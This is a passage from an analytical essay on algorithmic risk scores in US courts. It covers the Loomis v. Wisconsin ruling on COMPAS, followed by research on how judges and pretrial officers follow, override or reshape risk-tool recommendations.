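Defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and Loomis argued in part that he could not check the accuracy of a score whose formula Northpointe kept as a trade secret. He compared his case with *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on a report that the defence had not seen. The Wisconsin court found the comparison imperfect because Loomis had seen the same COMPAS report as the judge and could check its 21 listed questions and answers, such as how often police had arrested him.

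That reply addresses mistakes in the answers but not in the formula. Even the number of inputs was unclear to outsiders, and a defendant going through the questionnaire could not have known which answers counted. "Machine Bias" said the scores were derived from 137 questions. In 2018, equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected to researchers repeating that number, explaining that most of the items concerned a person's needs and did not enter the risk score.

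The evidence on accuracy was mixed too. New York had found COMPAS satisfactory. In 2007, reviewers for California's prison system found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 study there was more favourable to the general score than to the violence score. Wisconsin had not tested the tool on its own population. The justices cited ProPublica's error rates and noted Northpointe's objection, but said they could not judge the science.

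Loomis also claimed a right to an individualised sentence. His expert witness, David Thompson, compared COMPAS to car insurance, which sorts drivers into groups. The court accepted the description and agreed that a sentence based mainly on a score would raise a constitutional problem. It cited an example from Wisconsin's corrections department: a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and past failures on supervision will score medium or high for violence even without having committed a violent offence. But the justices held that a score weighed with other facts can help individualise a sentence by giving the judge more complete information.

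Loomis's last claim concerned COMPAS's use of gender. The court held that considering gender improved accuracy and so served defendants as well as the state. ProPublica's Broward County data support the point about accuracy. The county did not use Northpointe's separate version for women, and women rated high risk there reoffended less often than men with the same rating, 47.5 percent compared with 61.2 percent. Accuracy would not have been enough under *Craig v. Boren*, an equal protection case about beer sales, but Loomis had not made an equal protection claim.

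### What the court allowed

The ruling lets judges consider COMPAS scores when diverting low-risk people from prison, deciding whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and setting the conditions of supervision. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how long the sentence should be, and a score may not be the determining factor in deciding whether supervision is safe. A judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

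In Wisconsin, every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must now carry written warnings that the formula is secret, that scores identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals, and that some studies raise questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minorities as high risk. The report must also warn that nobody has validated the tool in Wisconsin and that its makers designed it for corrections departments, not for sentencing. The state can update the warning about validation if someone validates the tool there.

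Loomis lost under these rules because the trial judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. His lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned the tool. Those facts make it hard to show that the score harmed Loomis. But the test is easy to satisfy in later cases, because almost any judge can cite the offence and the record as independent reasons. A judge's own recollection is also poor evidence of how much a score mattered. Permitted and forbidden uses are hard to separate too, since deciding that a man can't be supervised safely in the community will often amount to deciding to imprison him.

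All seven justices supported the result, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), but two wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that a judge may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, and complained that the court did not understand COMPAS. At the hearing, neither side's lawyer could explain much about how it worked. The court had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief, which Abrahamson called a mistake because the court "needed all the help it could get".

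Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, argued that the court had failed to protect Loomis's right to due process. The written warnings are a weak substitute for access to the formula. A judge who reads that "some studies" have raised questions about how the scores classify minorities doesn't learn how large the errors are or in which direction to correct for them, and so has no way to decide whether a Black defendant's 8 should count as a 7 or a 5.

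Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to take the case in October 2016. The justices invited the federal government's opinion in March 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*) and declined to hear the case later that year (Wikipedia, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*). The refusal set no national rule, so the Wisconsin decision binds only Wisconsin. *Constitutional Dimensions of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Brenner, Suk Gersen and colleagues, 2020) examines further challenges in state and federal courts, based on equal protection as well as due process.

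### The primer beside the later dispute

Christin's revised version raises proxies, secrecy and constitutional limits, which all became central issues in 2016. It does not name COMPAS, measure error rates by race or develop a due process argument like Loomis's. The summary of the original primer does not mention COMPAS either.

Timing explains much of this. The Broward figures did not exist in October 2015. Sarah Desmarais, who had reviewed research on 19 American tools with Jay Singh in 2013, told ProPublica that she could find no substantial body of US studies on racial bias in the scores. But in 2006 Kevin Whiteacre had published a small study of 532 men in a work-release programme who were scored with the LSI-R. The tool wrongly classified 42.7 percent of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7 percent of white men. ProPublica later used the same method of counting errors by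 group. A survey in 2015 could have raised the question of error rates, even if it could not have answered it for COMPAS.

The revised version acknowledges comments from Julia Angwin, the lead reporter on "Machine Bias". It does not describe them, and the acknowledgement is not evidence that either project influenced the other.

Vermont legislators received the revised version as a submission in 2021, five years after *Loomis*. It clearly explained where courts use scores and why people object to them, but legislators would have needed other sources for the error rates and the conflict between measures of fairness. Researchers have also cited the primer, including in the 2025 study of large urban courts.

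## What judges do with the scores

The *Loomis* rules assume that judges can read a risk score, give it limited weight and set it aside when other facts weigh against it. In the revised version of the primer, Christin used the history of federal sentencing to explain why she doubted this would be so simple.

Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act in 1984 to curb the discretion of federal judges, who could give very different sentences for the same crime. The guidelines that followed tie the sentence to the offence, but prosecutors choose the charges. If the same conduct could support a charge carrying 10 to 16 months or one carrying 30 to 37, the prosecutor's choice affects the sentence far more than anything left to the judge. The reform thus moved much of the discretion to prosecutors, who do not have to explain their choices in open court. Christin argued that risk scores could move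 it again, to whoever enters the data or interprets the result.

The comparison is imperfect because the federal guidelines bound judges until a Supreme Court ruling in 2005, whereas courts mostly treat risk scores as advice. Christin therefore needed to explain how advice could constrain a judge, and she made three predictions.

"Courts and Predictive Algorithms" predicted that officials would find scores hard to override. Psychologists had already documented automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's advice even when other information should count against it, though mostly in fields such as medicine. The primer also predicted that scores would anchor sentences, meaning that a number seen early would pull the final decision towards it. Experiments by Birte Englich and colleagues in 2006 had found that irrelevant numbers, even a throw of dice, influenced the sentences that legal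 professionals proposed. Finally, the primer predicted that officials would override scores more often to detain defendants than to release them. Judges have an incentive to do this, because they may read in the newspaper about a released defendant who hurt someone but can't find out whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. In 2015 these predictions were plausible but largely untested on judges using real risk scores.

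### Judges who ignore the scores

Christin's fieldwork soon provided evidence against the first prediction. From 2015 she studied three criminal courts in the United States and one in France, interviewing judges, defence lawyers and probation officers. Stanford News reported in 2017 that many judges and prosecutors did not use the tools, and that some distrusted them because for-profit companies had built them. Christin's *Algorithms in practice* (2017) calls the gap between official enthusiasm and daily work "decoupling", and describes how staff dragged their feet, gamed the tools or openly criticised them. Journalists had reacted similarly to software that counted their readers. Their managers had it installed on every computer, but some writers avoided looking at it.

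Brayne and Christin (2021), in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, compared a midsized criminal court with a large urban police department. In both, they found foot-dragging and data obfuscation, which means manipulating the data in a system so that it becomes useless. Police and legal professionals feared that the software would devalue their skills and help managers watch them. They resisted partly to keep control over their own work, so a more accurate tool would not necessarily have won them over.

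The clearest case of neglect comes from Pennsylvania, where Pruss interviewed 23 officials, including 15 judges, about the state's sentencing tool. Only two of the judges regularly consulted it, and neither could recall it changing their decision to order a pre-sentence report. Several asked her to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form. One phoned a supervising judge during the interview because they did not believe their county had such a tool. The state commission's data also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports. Only 15 of the 86 judges Pruss approached agreed to talk, but they probably knew more about the tool than their colleagues, so the sample probably does not understate its use.

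Pennsylvania is a weak test of whether judges can resist a score, because the form shows them only the note "Additional Information Recommended," which might be much easier to overlook than "high risk." Most judges already had settled habits about when to order a report. Some also had a good reason to ignore the note, since a report can take 60 days or longer and a low-risk defendant might spend that time in jail. Over half of the judges wanted different information, such as how each possible sentence would affect reoffending, and a few strongly supported other risk tools.

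Judges elsewhere report agreeing with the tools more often. In a 2019 national survey by Matthew DeMichele and colleagues, which Sino Esthappan cites in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, 79 percent of judges said they always or often made decisions consistent with a pretrial tool's recommendation. But a judge who would have released the defendant anyway also counts as agreeing, so the figure doesn't show that judges defer to the tool. To find out whether the tool changed judges' decisions, researchers need to compare decisions made with and without it.

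### How recommendations influence decisions

In June 2011, Kentucky judges, who already received each defendant's predicted risk, also began to receive a recommendation not to set money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared these cases with high-risk ones, for which judges received no recommendation. Decisions not to set money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, a relative increase of about 50 percent. The risk information had not changed, so a judge who treated the tool purely as information would have had no reason to act differently.

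Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges. If a released defendant committed a crime, some of the blame would fall on the legislature that had written the recommendation. This differs from automation bias, because a judge can doubt the prediction and still welcome the protection. It also means that whoever decides which scores trigger which advice can influence bail decisions without changing the formula.

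Bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city also seem to have responded to recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that release rates there dropped sharply at the score where the tool's recommendation switched from release to detention. Defendants just above and just below that score have almost the same predicted risk, so the recommendation itself probably caused the drop.

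The best evidence of anchoring in sentencing comes from research on guidelines that predates the primer. Albright describes a 2012 study in which Shawn Bushway and colleagues looked at cases where officials had made arithmetic mistakes in calculating the recommended sentence. The mistaken recommendations, whether too high or too low, still influenced the sentences judges gave. This supports Christin's prediction for cases where judges receive a recommended sentence. A risk score, however, does not give a number of months, so the judge has to decide what "high risk" should mean for the prison term.

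The influence of risk tools also seems to fade over time. Esthappan cites research by Megan Stevenson showing that Kentucky judges' use of the tool rose sharply, then fell just as sharply, as official support waned. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the effect of Virginia's sentencing tool also weakened. If scores influenced judges mainly by anchoring, it is not clear why that influence would weaken. The anchoring prediction holds up for explicit recommendations, at least at first, but nobody has shown that a risk score without a recommendation anchors prison terms in real courts.

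### Whom overrides help and hurt

Albright found that Kentucky's recommendation increased lenient bail less for Black defendants than for white defendants with identical scores. Most of that difference arose because judges who served areas with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the lenient recommendation. Judges in one county can therefore widen the state's racial gap by mostly ignoring the tool, even if each of them treats Black and white defendants alike. Pruss, citing earlier research on Kentucky, adds that the reform did not increase the total number of releases.

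In Virginia, the sentencing tool recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, as summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that judges departed from its advice in predictable ways. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences than the tool advised, while Black defendants received longer ones. The racial pattern may reflect bias, but the judges could also have been responding to facts missing from the data.

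In Virginia, overrides also had a benefit. The tool counted youth as a risk factor, so following it strictly would have lengthened young people's sentences. Judges prevented much of that by departing from its recommendations. A rule against overrides would have removed this leniency along with a racial disparity.

Christin's prediction about detention is harder to settle. Analysts at Upturn, which had co-hosted the 2015 conference, found in preliminary data that judges often detained people with low scores, according to Undark's *A Calculating Look at Criminal Justice* (2018). Esthappan's interviews with 27 judges in four large urban courts in 2022 and 2023, along with 50 hours of observing hearings in one of them, help explain why. Judges feared public anger if they released someone who then committed a violent crime, but faced no comparable consequence for jailing a low-risk person. At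 one hearing, a judge interrupted a public defender who was citing a client's low score and ordered detention because the client had allegedly carried a gun with an extended magazine.

But the same judge described dismissing a high score for a 62-year-old accused of possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history. Another judge admitted using scores to justify bail conditions that a victim opposed. The judges in Esthappan's study cited scores when the scores supported a decision they found hard to defend, and began with "despite the risk score" when the scores did not. His evidence is mostly judges' own accounts, and he did not count overrides in each direction.

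Angelova and colleagues found that judges often overrode the algorithm for both low-risk and high-risk defendants. But after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the less accurate judges in their study became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. Judges therefore do face pressure to detain, especially after an alarming case, but their overrides do not always favour detention. There is stronger evidence that overrides treat groups unequally.

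### Whether judges should follow the tool

The advocates' strongest evidence is a simulation that Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published in 2018 using bail cases from New York. They trained a machine-learning model on past defendants and estimated what would have happened if the model had chosen whom to release. "Crime" in the simulation mostly meant failing to appear in court. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the model could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 percent, while also reducing racial disparities.

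The potential gain was so large because judges ranked defendants poorly. They released people with a 75 percent predicted risk at almost the same rate as people with a 48 percent risk. They tended to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and jailing low-risk people accused of something serious. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than the judges, which suggests that inconsistency from case to case was part of the problem.

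Researchers who run such simulations have to guess what jailed defendants would have done if released. Assuming they would have behaved like released defendants with the same record is risky, because the judge may have seen something in court that isn't in the data. Kleinberg and colleagues relied on New York's random assignment of cases to judges. A lenient judge releases some of the people a strict judge would jail, so the researchers could use those people's later behaviour to estimate what some jailed defendants would have done. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to try different assumptions.

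Angelova and colleagues used similar reasoning to ask whether judges' overrides improve on a tool they actually had. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants. A fair test compares them with the 70 who had the lowest scores, so that both methods release the same number and differ only in whom they choose. If the judge's 70 miss court or get arrested more often than the lowest-scoring 70 would, the overrides have made the choice worse.

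On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better, apparently by making good use of information it did not have. Nearly 70 percent of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address, which predicted little. The sample had 62 judges, so the successful group was about six people. They resembled their colleagues in age, politics and experience, though fewer had worked in law enforcement. A court would therefore struggle to identify them in advance and trust only their overrides.

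These results do not justify following every tool. In a different court, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that the PSA's recommendations classified defendants less accurately than judges working alone, and that following them would have led to unnecessary cash bail. Kleinberg's model was a flexible algorithm fitted to New York's own cases and the PSA is a nine-item checklist, so evidence that one works is only weak evidence that the other does.

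Even a good model may achieve little in practice, because judges can override it. All of the simulated improvement comes from cases where the judge and the algorithm would have decided differently, and those are the cases in which a judge has a reason to override. A court could report a high rate of agreement with its tool and still miss nearly all of the benefit.

### The randomised trial

The first randomised field trial of a risk tool in court gives the most direct evidence on judges' decisions. It compared decisions made with and without the PSA in 1,891 cases. Judges who received the PSA followed its recommendation about 70 percent of the time. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges' false positive and false negative rates did not differ significantly between cases with and without the PSA, and this held across race and gender.

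Judges could have made many of the recommended choices without the PSA, so the 70 percent figure does not show how many decisions it determined. If they would have made the recommended choice in 67 percent of cases anyway, the PSA raised agreement by only three percentage points.

The trial may also have missed small effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider it reasonably large because the main outcomes occurred in close to 30 percent of cases. But if half the cases were in each group, the margin of error for such an outcome would be about 4 percentage points either way, and wider for error rates, which use only some of the cases. The trial could easily have missed an improvement of 2.4 points, the amount by which overrides worsened outcomes in the city Angelova studied. It is good evidence that the PSA doesn't transform bail decisions, but much weaker evidence that it has no effect.

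Before-and-after studies have found more favourable results. A 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration. At that ratio, a 40 percent incarceration rate would fall to about 30 percent. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the trial deserves more weight even though it covered only one tool.

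Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available research shows no sign of over-reliance on risk tools. Christin's first prediction has therefore held up the worst of the three. Busy courts still give some reason for caution. One judge told Esthappan that a score was most useful when he had just rushed into the courtroom and had no time to read the file. Esthappan's interviewees in these courts most often said that a pretrial hearing lasted five minutes.

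### Discretion outside the courtroom

The broader argument about displaced discretion has held up better. In *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, Green argues that risk tools create "numerous sites of discretion" instead of removing it, and Brayne and Christin conclude that discretion moves to less visible parts of an organisation, where officials are less accountable. The most detailed evidence comes from *Overriding (In)justice* (2024), for which Riley interviewed 74 people, mostly pretrial officers and their supervisors, and visited eight jurisdictions. Pretrial officers interview defendants, calculate their scores and report to the judge.

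Virginia's tool includes a question about whether the defendant has a job, defined in training as working at least 20 hours a week. One officer told Riley that he counted informal work whether or not the person paid tax on it, because he thought the question was meant to measure structured use of time. A stricter colleague might record the same defendant as unemployed. If that adds a point, it could move someone near a cut-off into a higher category, and the judge would see only the result.

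Some defendants get no score. Officers in one Virginia jurisdiction suspected that jail staff avoided arranging interviews by falsely reporting that defendants had declined them. A public defender told Riley that courts hold a missing score against a defendant if the file records a lack of cooperation.

Tools without an interview, such as the PSA, avoid that problem but still leave choices to officials. The PSA counts earlier violent convictions, so officials must decide which offences in the local criminal code are violent. The manager of a rural pretrial agency told Riley that counties in her state interpreted the same factors differently, partly because the state had told them to fill in the software's fields in whatever way made most sense to them. Two defendants with the same history could therefore get different scores, even though the tool was meant to make courts consistent.

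Officers in Virginia can also override the recommendation formally, but then they must give the court a written reason. Changing an answer on the form can have the same effect but leaves no explanation. When a judge follows the resulting recommendation, researchers will count the case as agreement with the tool, although an officer's judgment may have decided it. Riley's interviews cannot show how often this happens or whom it favours, and court records are little help because they usually contain only the answer the officer entered.
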